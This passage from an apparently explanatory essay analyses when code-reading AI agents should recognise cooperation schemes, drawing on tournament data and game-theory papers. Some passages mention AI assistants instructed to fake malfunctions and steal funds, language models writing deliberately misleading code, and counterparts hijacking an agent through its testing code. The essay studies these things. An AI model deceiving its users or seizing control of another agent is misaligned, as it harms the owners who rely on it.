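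Recognizing B is a net loss, but not because of forgery. Five of every seven counterparts with a B certificate are genuine, far above the one-third threshold, and accepting them gains 0.08 before the other losses are subtracted. The largest loss comes from the attack risk, which is also the hardest number to estimate because it is the probability of a rare event. B would be worth recognizing if a successful attack happened in fewer than 6 meetings per 10,000 instead of 10. A would still be worth recognizing at 30 per 10,000. So a developer with only a rough estimate of the attack risk can be fairly confident about A, but not about B.

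B's added attack risk also depends on how the developer builds the agent. If A and B used the same code to read certificates, supporting A would already expose the agent to most of B's attack risk. With no added attack risk, B would net +0.06, and its break-even share would fall to 2%.

Higher stakes also help B. If every payoff in the game is multiplied by a factor s while the inspection and attack costs stay the same, B's gain after forgeries becomes 0.08·s. The fixed costs are 0.12, so B has a net gain when s is greater than 1.5. This result doesn't hold if what a successful attacker takes also grows with the stakes.

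### Diminishing returns

So far each counterpart has used one scheme, but some developers will support several. Suppose half of B's users, 2.5% of all counterparts, also hold A certificates. A then reaches 22.5% of counterparts and nets 0.45 − 0.17 = 0.28, which raises the average payoff to 2.28. Adding B as well reaches only another 2.5%, for a net of 0.05 − 0.14 = −0.09. To break even, B must reach 7% of counterparts that A does not, so if A already covers half of B's users, 14% of counterparts would have to use B.

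Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) defines this to mean that adding an item to a smaller set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the smaller one. When one shared scheme is enough for cooperation, M(K) is a simple kind of submodular function that *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* (2021) calls a coverage function. It counts each thing that at least one chosen item reaches exactly once.

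Subtracting costs from such a function is also a familiar problem. *Curvature Beyond Positivity* (2026) gives the example of a sensor whose installation costs more than its information is worth. Choosing the best set one item at a time can go wrong here, because an early choice may become redundant. Suppose three schemes X, Y and Z have these potential partners:

| Partners' schemes | Share |
|---|---|
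| X and Y | 10% |
| X and Z | 10% |
| Y only | 8% |
| Z only | 8% |

X costs 0.13 in total, and Y and Z cost 0.10 each. On its own, X has the highest net value: it reaches 20% of counterparts and nets 0.27, while Y and Z each reach 18% and net 0.26. Once X is included, Y and Z each reach another 8% and net 0.06, so all three pass the rule and together net 0.39. But Y and Z reach the same 36% of counterparts without X, so dropping X loses no partners and raises the net to 0.52.

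A developer therefore also has to remove any scheme whose costs exceed what the agent would lose without it. *Curvature Beyond Positivity* proves that adding items greedily and then pruning guarantees a certain fraction of the best possible value when returns diminish. *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) instead changes the greedy step by discounting gains in the early rounds while subtracting costs in full, which delays items with high costs. With three rounds, the procedure would multiply the gains by 4/9, then 2/3, then 1. X's first score would be 0.178 − 0.13 = 0.048 and Y's would be 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06, so it would start with Y, add Z and then reject X.

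With few candidate schemes, a computer can evaluate the formula for every possible set, so the developer needs neither method. Ten schemes, for example, make 1,024 sets.

Trying every set also handles cases where returns don't diminish. Suppose 10% of counterparts cooperate only with agents that support two particular schemes, and each scheme costs 0.05. Supporting only one reaches nobody and loses 0.05, so the rule rejects both. Supporting both gains 0.20 at a cost of 0.10, for a net gain of 0.10.

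In games with more than one way to cooperate, adding an option can lower the value even before any costs. In the meeting game of DiGiovanni and colleagues, an assistant can announce a set of outcomes that its owner would accept in place of no meeting. Adding the compromise slot, which gives each owner 1, to this set helps against some counterparts. Against others, the rule for choosing among jointly acceptable outcomes may pick the compromise where the owner would otherwise have gotten a better slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve this by making the set depend on the counterpart's program, so that the assistant offers the compromise only where it helps.

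### Simplifications

The example ignores the small probability ε with which an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates blindly. With ε = 0.05, an agent that always defects gets 1.15 from each FairBot, so the first row of the table should be 1.03 and the proof test gains 0.97 instead of 1.00. The rows that include the proof test don't change. An agent with its own ε-grounded simulation test would also sometimes cooperate blindly with counterparts that defect. In this example, adding that test to the proof test would lower the agent's average payoff by 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 per meeting.

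The example also assumes that the agent runs every test on every counterpart. The agent could instead run B's test only on counterparts that its other tests rejected, but B would still be at −0.02 even if inspection were free. The example also leaves out what the developer spends once to build support for each scheme. If support for A takes 1,000 units to build, the developer recovers them only after about 4,350 meetings.

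A larger omission is the counterpart that cooperates whatever the agent does. The formula assumes that a rejected counterpart defects, but the agent gets 4 by rejecting this one and 3 by cooperating with it. If 10% of counterparts were of this kind, PrudentBot's additional test would raise the expected payoff by 0.10 over DUPOC's, which equals the payoff lost to running the whole proof test.

Whether to take that gain depends on who wrote the program. Oesterheld told Filan that nobody would want to cooperate with a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it. But an author who knows the field may have picked the program at random from a list. One program on the list always cooperates, the next cooperates only with agents that cooperate with the first, and so on. Suppose a fraction q of such an author's programs always cooperate, and the rest defect against any agent that exploits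 these unconditional cooperators. Exploiting them gives an average payoff of 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, while cooperating with all the programs gives 3, so exploitation is better only if q is above 2/3.

Finally, the shares stay fixed in the example, although forgers can adapt and other developers may respond to what an agent accepts. Each extra percentage point of genuine A users that the agent didn't already reach would add 0.02 to the average payoff, and each extra point of forgers would subtract 0.01.

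## Where can a prior over counterpart designs come from?

The worked example used made-up shares of counterpart designs, but a developer has to estimate the real ones. No one has surveyed the programs that agents will meet, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from source-reading programs that people have submitted to tournaments, similar programs that researchers have had language models write, and sometimes knowledge of who wrote a counterpart and why.

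### What people submit to tournaments

Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong in 2013. Under the rules in *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme that took the counterpart's code and returned a move. The example entry works like TitForTatBot. Each program played every other program but not a copy of itself, so a program that cooperated only with exact copies would have gained nothing by doing so.

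*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) covers 21 entries. The top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points. They all ignored the counterpart's code and chose their moves at random, and the winner was biased toward defecting.

Much of this ranking was luck. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter ran the same programs another 100 times, each of the three averaged about 26.1. The original winner fell to third place, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh. A program that had scored 33 in the original run came first. An entry with complicated code came second, and according to another commenter it never cooperated with anyone.

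At least seven of the tournament's 21 programs ignored what the counterpart would do: three chose at random, three always cooperated and one always defected. The best reply to each of the seven is to defect. A prior based on this tournament would give at least a third of its weight to programs that don't respond to their counterparts, and would favor an agent that tests whether its counterpart responds.

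Some entrants tried to form a prior themselves and got it wrong. One read the discussion before the deadline, saw more interest in enforcing cooperation than in exploiting weak programs, and concluded that a program that always cooperates would do well. The program finished near the bottom. Another commenter thought the serious entrants had prepared for one another and neglected the very simple programs. A third entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated a counterpart that used a common Scheme function.

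The entry closest to an ε-grounded FairBot was BloodyShrimp's. It mostly simulated its counterpart and copied the result, but it also tried to exploit counterparts whose code changed size during simulation. It averaged 34.37 points in the 100 extra runs, placing fourth. This is modest evidence for the simulation design, which *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) later presented without the exploit.

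A later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold drew more entries under different rules. Entrants wrote up to 240 characters of JavaScript, and each pair of programs played between 1 and 100 rounds, so a program could respond to past moves as well as to code. *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* lists 62 submissions. The organizer, Isaac King, removed eight before play, mostly for changing variables outside the program, and another twelve during play, eight of them for syntax errors. That left 42 programs, so almost a third of the submissions broke the rules or didn't work.

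The winner scored 85 points and was the only program to beat the 84 that each would have earned if all had cooperated. It simulated the counterpart's current move, and then its next two moves if the winner defected twice. If the simulated counterpart cooperated and then defected twice, the winner copied the counterpart's previous move in each round. Otherwise it always defected, so it exploited programs that cooperate unconditionally and cooperated with those that retaliate, much as PrudentBot does in a single round.

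The program that in effect always defected came second of 21 in the LessWrong reruns, but the plain always-defect program came 26th of 42 on Manifold. Always cooperating did badly in both tournaments and came last on Manifold.

Incentives also shaped the Manifold entries. Spectators and entrants could bet on the result, and one entrant, who expected to profit by betting on a rival's program, submitted three programs that helped it win. Filan, who placed third, realized afterwards that he should have entered two programs that cooperated only with his third. Many entrants also looked in the counterpart's code for text that would mean "cooperate" on its own, although a program can contain that text and still defect. A developer can't assume that designs would appear in the same shares in a setting without bets or character limits.

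These samples are also too small to measure rare designs. In the worked example, scheme B was worth recognizing if more than 7% of counterparts used it. If exactly 7% did, a random sample of 21 programs would include no users of scheme B 22% of the time. The sample would need 42 programs to bring that chance below 5%.

### What language models write

Many future counterparts may be programs that a language model wrote for its user. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had an open-weight model, Kimi-K2, describe a strategy in words and then turn it into Python. It wrote programs for a ten-move Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. The researchers told the model either to maximize its score, to do so cooperatively and without deception, or to do so with deception where that would help.

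The agents' instructions changed the programs they wrote. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each new program by comparing it with the opponent's previous one. The agents with the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defenses and sometimes copied an opponent's logic. The agents with the deceptive instruction tried most often to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. The plain score-maximizers did some of both.

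Deception brought little benefit. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents, which lost only moderately to the other two. The researchers then simulated populations in which types with above-average payoffs become more common. The plain score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma both the cooperative and the deceptive types could persist.

Over the ten rounds of rewriting, the programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler and settled on variants of copying the opponent's last move. A one-shot game has no previous move to copy, so the first-round programs are better evidence about one-shot counterparts than the tenth-round programs. But even the first-round programs came from a single model and were written for a ten-move game.

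A developer can run a similar experiment for their own case, using the models and instructions that counterpart developers are likely to use. Playing the resulting programs against each candidate agent measures the share that cooperates, without sorting them into named designs. This is cheaper than organizing a tournament and can produce thousands of programs. But the programs share the chosen models' tendencies, so a large sample doesn't make up for a wrong guess about which models counterpart developers use.

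### What the author's identity adds

Sometimes a developer knows who wrote the counterpart. If both parties run the same company's system, the prior can put most of its weight on exact copies. Oesterheld told Filan that two copies of one model playing each other is a normal situation. He also imagined a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities. The charity wants others to respond to its code, so it has a reason to write a program whose cooperation depends on theirs.

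An agent may also need to treat the same code differently depending on who wrote it. As the last section explained, exploiting a program that always cooperates can benefit the agent if the program's author was careless and backfire if the author was an expert. Because the code is identical in both cases, the agent needs information about the author to tell them apart.

### How much the prior matters

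Duclaux and colleagues worked out what eight programs do against one another, which makes it possible to compare priors without running a tournament. Five of the programs are familiar: DUPOC, CUPOD, TitForTatBot, DefectBot and CooperateBot, which always cooperates. The other three simulate the counterpart:

- DBot runs the counterpart against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the counterpart does.
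- OBot cooperates only if the counterpart cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the counterpart cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the counterpart cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues use payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Each is 1 less than the payoff used so far, so the differences between programs stay the same. The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column. The averages, which they don't calculate, assume that all eight counterparts are equally likely.

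| | Cooperate-Bot | Defect-Bot | TitFor-TatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 | 1.875 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.625 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.375 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 | 0.875 |
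| **CUPOD** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.875 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 | 0 |

DUPOC has the highest average, but 9 of its 15 points come from defecting on DBot, EBot and CUPOD, all of which cooperate with it. It also does at least as well as TitForTatBot in every column, so no prior over these eight programs would make TitForTatBot the better choice.

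The asterisks mark outcomes that rest on a convention. DBot cooperates with DUPOC because DUPOC's search for a proof fails when it faces DefectBot. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove this failure within its own length limit. Whether it can do so is an open question, which also affects PrudentBot and arises with EBot too. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that DUPOC finds no proof, so it defects. They also analyze the opposite assumption, under which both programs cooperate in these pairings. DUPOC's average then falls to 1.625, tying it with TitForTatBot, which does better than DUPOC whenever DBot and EBot together are more common than OBot and CUPOD.

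Suppose the developer expects a fraction c of counterparts to always cooperate and the rest to be DUPOC. DUPOC earns 2 from both. DefectBot earns 3 from the cooperators and nothing from DUPOC, for an average of 3c. Under the default convention, DefectBot is therefore the best of the eight programs when c is above 2/3, although it had the second-lowest average under the uniform prior. Under the opposite assumption, DBot and EBot exploit the cooperators and cooperate with DUPOC, so they average 3c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + c, which is more than DUPOC or DefectBot earns for any mix of the two kinds.

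A prior that gives every program equal weight still depends on which programs are on the list. Duclaux and colleagues use a uniform prior in another part of their work, and warn that it may be inappropriate when some programs are known to be more common. They also study a longer list of twelve programs, which adds CIMCIC and three others. With a uniform prior over these twelve and the same convention, CIMCIC averages 2.17 and DUPOC 1.92. The whole difference comes from DupocTrollBot, a program that defects only against DUPOC, so a developer who left it off the list would see no difference between the two averages.

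### When both sides are wrong

Suppose two developers both expect 70% of counterparts to be CooperateBots and 30% to be DUPOCs. Under the default convention, each submits DefectBot and expects a payoff of 2.1. When their programs meet, both defect and each developer gets 0, whereas two DUPOCs would have earned 2 each. The developers are in a subjective equilibrium, since each made the best choice given a mistaken prior.

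The developers may not discover their mistake from the result. If they see only the moves, each will conclude that the counterpart was DUPOC, which also defects against DefectBot. To learn that their prior was wrong, they have to read the other program or meet many more counterparts.

Such beliefs can look reasonable, as in the meeting game of DiGiovanni and colleagues. Each owner there expects the other to submit a program that insists on its own slot but gives way to one that always insists. Submitting such a program is sensible because it gets its own slot against programs that yield and avoids a clash with programs that always insist.

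DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need better priors. Each owner submits a program that has a default plan and can renegotiate. If both programs can renegotiate, they compute the outcome of their default plans. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they switch to it. In the meeting game, both could replace a clash with the compromise slot. The paper proves that an owner will always want some program of this kind, whatever else it believes about the other's program, if it is certain that no counterpart will punish its willingness to renegotiate and if it chooses renegotiation when the expected payoffs are equal.

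The guarantee doesn't remove the recognition problem. A program renegotiates only after checking that the counterpart has the same structure, so renegotiation is itself a scheme that both sides have to recognize.

### Choosing without a trusted prior

A developer may have too little evidence to estimate the share of each counterpart design. Two rules from decision theory let the developer choose a program without these shares. The worst-case rule selects the program whose lowest payoff is highest. Minimax regret selects the program whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a program's payoff against a given counterpart and the best payoff any available program could get against it.

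Suppose there are two schemes, G and H. Supporting G lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2 per meeting and supporting H lowers it by 0.6, including attack risk. As in the earlier sections, cooperation gives 3 and mutual defection gives 1. A counterpart that uses neither scheme always defects.

| The agent supports | Counterpart uses G | Counterpart uses H | Counterpart uses neither | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
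|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| G only | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| H only | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| G and H | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent supports neither scheme, because that guarantees it a payoff of 1. Under minimax regret, it supports both, because its payoff is then never more than 0.8 below the best it could have got.

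The worst-case rule makes sense when an opponent chooses which program the agent will meet, or when the owner can't accept any loss. But a single possible defector makes it reject every scheme whose support has any downside, even if nearly everyone uses G. It can also rank very different programs equally. In the eight-program table, DUPOC, OBot and DefectBot tie because each has a lowest payoff of 0.

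Minimax regret accounts for missed cooperation, and it selects DUPOC from the eight programs. DUPOC's largest regret is 2, against OBot, where CooperateBot earns 2 and DUPOC earns 0. Every other program has a largest regret of 3 or 4. DUPOC remains the choice under both assumptions about the unsettled outcomes.

But the rule gives rare counterparts as much influence as common ones. If 20% of counterparts use G and 5% use H, the agent averages only 0.7 by supporting both. It would average 1 by supporting neither and 1.2 by supporting only G.

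The minimax-regret choice also depends on options that aren't chosen. Suppose the developer learns that half of the counterparts that use neither scheme are copies of one exact-copy program. Submitting that program would earn an average of 2 in the "neither" column and 1 in each of the other two. Its largest regret is 1.8, so it isn't chosen. But it raises the best possible payoff in the "neither" column from 1 to 2, which raises the largest regret of supporting both schemes from 0.8 to 1.8. Supporting only G still has a largest regret of 1.6, so the developer would now minimize the largest regret by dropping H, though nothing about H has changed.

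A rough range for the shares is often enough to avoid using either rule. Supporting G alone beats supporting neither scheme when more than 10% of counterparts use G, and adding H raises the expected payoff when more than 30% use H. If, based on the evidence, G's share is between 15% and 40% and H's is below 20%, supporting G alone is best for every prior in that range. If H's share could be anywhere between 20% and 40%, the evidence isn't enough to decide whether to add H, but a wrong choice lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.2 per meeting.

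## What does inspecting a counterpart cost, and when is it worth paying?

Even a good prior shows a developer only how common each design is. The agent still has to find out which design it has met, and some tests take far more computation than others.

### Comparing and simulating

The exact-copy program compares two texts and can stop at the first character that differs. For a program of 10,000 characters, this takes at most 10,000 comparisons, which require almost no computing time.

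Two ε-grounded FairBots take longer. Each program stops the chain with probability ε and otherwise starts another simulation, so a meeting takes (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 19 when ε is 0.05 and 99 when ε is 0.01. With ε = 0.05, about one meeting in twenty takes 58 or more simulations, roughly three times the average.

The number of simulations depends on both programs' ε. If one uses 0.01 and the other 0.05, the average is about 32. A developer who lowers ε from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore adds about 13 simulations to each meeting with a FairBot that stays at 0.05, but the agent cooperates blindly with fewer defectors. In the running example, 20% of counterparts are FairBots and 45% defect against a FairBot, so the change adds an average of about 2.7 simulations per meeting and avoids an average loss of 0.04 × 0.45 = 0.018. The change is worthwhile if each simulation lowers the agent's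 payoff by less than about 0.007.

Simulating a program means running whatever that program runs. An ε-grounded FairBot that meets a DUPOC, for example, has to run the DUPOC's proof search. Likewise, a counterpart that simulates the agent has to run all of the agent's tests. BudgetBot gives its counterpart one second and defects if those tests take longer, so slow inspection can lose the agent partners as well as use up computing time.

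Cooper and colleagues' version for three or more players, in which all programs share one sequence of random numbers, can take far more computation. With two players, a program at depth T runs both programs at every smaller depth, and each of those runs does the same, for a total of 3^T runs. At T = 19, the average depth for ε = 0.05, that is more than a billion runs. Storing and reusing each result reduces this to 38.

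Oesterheld agreed with Filan that the back-and-forth between two ε-grounded FairBots is wasteful, and suggested a shortcut similar to how compilers replace known patterns with faster code. An agent that detects that its counterpart is an ε-grounded FairBot could draw the depth of the chain of simulations at random without running the chain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent doesn't even need the depth. It can simply cooperate, because the last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it.

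When this shortcut misses a FairBot because its code is written unusually, the agent runs the chain instead, so the miss adds 19 simulations but doesn't lose any cooperation.

### Searching for proofs

Oesterheld gives a million characters as an example of DUPOC's limit on proof length. Checking every string up to that limit is infeasible, since even a two-symbol alphabet gives more than 10^30 strings of up to 100 characters. A practical proof search has to be selective, so it may miss a proof that exists.

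Two developers who work independently will probably choose different search limits. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved that their programs will still cooperate as long as both limits exceed a certain threshold. In the preprint, Critch (2016) adds to each limit an allowance that grows with the length of the counterpart's code. A developer can't make up for the other side's low limit by raising their own, because each program has to find its own proof.

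Filan observed that the proof that lets two DUPOCs cooperate takes a fixed amount of computation, while the simulation chain gets longer as ε shrinks. But a proof search can stop early only if it finds a proof. Otherwise it has to run to its limit, so it takes the most computation on counterparts that the agent ends up rejecting.

### The value of knowing

Whether a test is worth running depends on what the agent would do without it. Economists define the value of information as the average payoff of someone who learns a fact before choosing, minus the best average payoff they could get without learning it.

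Suppose a share p of counterparts will cooperate if the agent does, and the rest always defect. An agent that accepts everyone gets 3p on average, and one that rejects everyone gets 1. An agent that knows which kind it has met gets 3 from the first kind and 1 from the second, which averages 1 + 2p. The value of knowing is therefore the smaller of 2p and 1 − p:

| Share that would cooperate | Best choice without inspecting | Value of inspecting |
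|---|---|---|
| 3% | Reject everyone | 0.06 |
| 20% | Reject everyone | 0.40 |
| 33.3% | Either | 0.67 |
| 55% | Accept everyone | 0.45 |
| 95% | Accept everyone | 0.05 |

Inspection is worth most when the agent is closest to indifferent, which is at p = 1/3 with these payoffs, and little when nearly all counterparts are of one kind. A perfect test that costs 0.10 is worth running when p is between 5% and 90%, which includes the 55% in the running example.

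### When the other side expects inspection

This calculation treats p as fixed. But if owners choose programs knowing that others may inspect them, p depends on how often others inspect.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this with a trust game. Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If she does and the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so neither side gains anything.

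Bobble then shares enough of the code for Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it will do. She hands over the money only if it cooperates there. The model assumes that the assistant can't tell the sandbox from the real thing, or can't act on the difference. The table gives the gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
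|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Inspect first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice always inspected, Bobble would never defect. But then she would learn nothing from inspecting, so she would save the $7,000 and trust blindly, and Bobble would defect again. In the equilibrium with inspection, Bobble therefore defects at random 7% of the time, and Alice inspects at random 5/6 of the time and trusts blindly otherwise. Compared with walking out, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

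Bobble's 7% makes Alice indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, because inspecting saves her $100,000 in 7% of cases, or $7,000 on average, which is what it costs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the expected benefit of inspecting equals its cost in any equilibrium where the inspector inspects sometimes but not always. If the benefit were greater than the cost, she would always inspect, and if it were smaller, she never would.

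Alice inspects 5/6 of the time, which makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating earns Bobble $25,000 whether or not Alice inspects. Defecting earns $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she inspects, for an average of $25,000. This calculation doesn't include the price of inspection, so a lower price doesn't make Alice inspect more often. If inspecting cost $1,000, she would still do it 5/6 of the time, and Bobble would defect 1% of the time. Alice's gain would rise to $23,750 and Bobble's would stay the same. This equilibrium holds until the price reaches $20,000, where Alice's gain falls to zero.

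So a cheaper test may help a developer mainly by reducing the number of defectors. A developer who looks only at how often the agent runs the test would miss this benefit.

The option to inspect doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, inspecting would cost Alice $7,000 for at most a 28% chance of $25,000. That chance is worth no more than $7,000, so she walks out as before. Bobble has no reason to change, since a customer who walks out never sees what the assistant would do. Still, Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games where lack of trust is the only obstacle, cheap enough inspection always adds an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any equilibrium without inspection.

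### How inspection can do harm

In other games, simulation can make both players worse off. In one of the paper's examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second then puts the money in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to jail, so the first doesn't try to guess, and both are willing to start the business. If the first can cheaply simulate the second, the simulation reveals the password. The second foresees the theft and refuses the business, so neither earns the 100.

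Inspection can also hurt only the inspector, even when it is free and voluntary. Kovařík and colleagues give a game in which the column player chooses between L and R (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, the only equilibrium is (D, L), which gives the row player 2. If the row player can see the column player's choice before replying, the row player becomes a follower, and the column player does better by choosing R. The row player's best reply is then U, which gives a payoff of 1.

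A program whose code others can read gets the same advantage from being read, which matters when there is more than one way to cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues also change the trust game so that the assistant can cooperate in two ways, and Alice has to choose the matching way of trusting it. Each side gains $25,000 if they match and loses $999,000 if they don't. They point out that such a game can have several equilibria with inspection, one for each way of cooperating.

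The payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which Alice inspects every time. Suppose Bobble picks one of the two ways by coin flip. Trusting blindly would lose Alice $487,000 on average, so she always pays the $7,000 to inspect and gains $18,000, which is more than she gets in the original game. Bobble never defects, because Alice would always find out. She would still inspect every time if Bobble used one of the ways only 1% of the time.

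Schemes that reject each other's users create a milder version of this problem. Suppose an agent can present only one of two certificates at a time, and gets 3 if it presents the one its counterpart uses and 1 otherwise. Knowing which to present is worth, on average, 2 times the share of these counterparts that use the rarer scheme. If inspection costs 0.02, it is worthwhile when that share is above 1%.

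### Randomness that the inspector can't predict

By simulating the assistant, Alice's programmer learns exactly what it will do. But if the assistant uses random numbers that the programmer can't reproduce, the programmer learns only how likely it is to cooperate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that such randomness removes the benefit of inspecting in a plain trust game.

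In this version, Alice and a robot's owner, Bob, each gain $20,000 if she lends Bob money and the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. Inspecting the robot costs Alice $2,000. Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99% of the time is better for him, and Alice would still lend. He can keep lowering the rate until her expected profit from lending reaches zero, at 100/120, or about 83%. Alice can't recover the inspection fee, so once she has paid it, she will lend even if her expected profit is too small to cover the $2,000. Because she foresees this, she doesn't inspect, and she walks out as before.

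Inspection helps again if Alice can also trust Bob partially. Suppose she can make a safer loan that gives each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and moves $25,000 from her to Bob if it defects. Bob can't lower the cooperation rate below about 88%, because Alice would then switch to the safer loan, which is worth much less to him. With the payoffs above, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time, while Alice inspects about 31% of the time and otherwise makes the safer loan without looking. She gains about $3,400 on average and he gains about $17,200.

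Kovařík and colleagues find that this weaker kind of inspection also helps in some games that require both trust and coordination. It has an advantage over exact prediction where privacy matters. In the business example, a randomly generated password stays secret, so the second person can safely accept.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same weak spot as the plain trust game. An agent that accepts any counterpart from which it expects more than 1 will accept a program that cooperates 34% of the time. It then earns 1.02, and the gain of 0.02 doesn't cover an inspection cost of 0.10. A stricter standard fixes this, such as rejecting every program that cooperates with the agent less than 95% of the time. Alice can't hold to such a standard, because in the model she always makes the best reply to what she finds. An agent whose code is open to its counterparts can commit to the standard in advance,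 which gives the counterparts' developers a reason to meet it.

The counterpart can also make inspection easier or harder. Bob can clarify the robot's design if he wants Alice's trust, or obscure it if he doesn't. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that he could make inspection free for Alice, even by paying her to do it, because she would be tempted to take the money and look less carefully.

### Which test to run first

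An agent with several tests can stop as soon as one of them accepts the counterpart, which makes the order matter. Suppose test X costs c_X and accepts a share p_X of counterparts, test Y costs c_Y and accepts p_Y, and no counterpart passes both. The average cost per counterpart is then:

```
X first:  c_X + (1 − p_X)·c_Y
Y first:  c_Y + (1 − p_Y)·c_X
```

Running test X before test Y costs less on average when p_X / c_X is greater than p_Y / c_Y, where p is a test's acceptance share and c is its cost. The same comparison applies to any two neighboring tests in a longer sequence, so the agent should run its tests in order of p / c, highest first.

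In the running example, the certificate test for scheme A costs 0.02 and accepts 25% of counterparts, including the 5% with forged certificates. That is 12.5 per unit of cost. The proof test costs 0.10 and accepts 55%, or 5.5 per unit. Although the proof test accepts more than twice as many counterparts, the certificate test should come first:

| How the agent runs the tests | Average inspection cost |
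|---|---|
| Both tests on every counterpart | 0.120 |
| Proof test first | 0.100 + 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.109 |
| Certificate test first | 0.020 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.095 |

An agent that accepts both groups raises its average payoff from 2.23 to 2.255 by running the certificate test first and stopping if the counterpart passes. The order of the tests doesn't affect false acceptance or the attack risk, because hostile programs always fail the proof test and so reach the certificate test either way.

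The gap widens if failed proof searches cost more than successful ones. Suppose a success costs 0.01 and a failure 0.21, so the average in this population is still 0.10. The certificate test removes 25% of counterparts from further testing, all of which would have failed the proof test. Running the certificate test first then costs 0.0675 on average, compared with 0.109 for running the proof test first.

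Scheme B's certificate test also costs 0.02 but accepts only 7% of counterparts, an acceptance rate of 3.5 per unit of cost, so it should run last. Only 20% of counterparts reach it there, which cuts its average cost from 0.02 to 0.004, but B is still not worth supporting.

A test that rejects counterparts early lowers the average inspection cost in the same way. Suppose checking a list of known hostile programs costs 0.001 and identifies a third of the hostile programs, and none of the identified programs has a forged certificate. The check settles 5% of meetings, or 0.05/0.001 = 50 per unit of cost, so it goes first. The programs it identifies skip the other two tests, and the average inspection cost falls from 0.095 to 0.090.

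When tests overlap, the agent should credit each one only with the counterparts that earlier tests haven't settled. A simulation test accepts the same 55% of counterparts as the proof test. If it cost 0.02, it would come first and the proof test would accept nobody new, so the agent should drop the proof test. An agent using simulation sometimes cooperates blindly with defectors, which costs 0.0225 at ε = 0.05, but the total of 0.0425 is less than half the cost of the proof search.

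## How much does each added scheme expose an agent to exploitation?

A counterpart can use a test to hurt an agent's owner in two ways. It can pass the test and then defect (false acceptance), or it can break the code that runs the test and take control of the agent. Stricter tests reduce false acceptance but do little to prevent takeovers, because a counterpart can attack the testing code without passing the test.

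### How many defectors a scheme can carry

The owner gains 2 from a genuine partner, which cooperates if the agent does, and loses 1 to a defector. Accepting a group therefore benefits the owner only if more than a third of its members are genuine.

This threshold equals the loss from a defector divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a genuine partner. Here the loss is 1 and the gain is 2, so the threshold is 1/3. In the trust game from the last section, Alice gains $25,000 if the assistant cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, so trusting blindly is profitable for her on average only if more than 100/125, or 80%, of such assistants cooperate. A recognizer that is accurate enough for one game can therefore accept far too many defectors for another.

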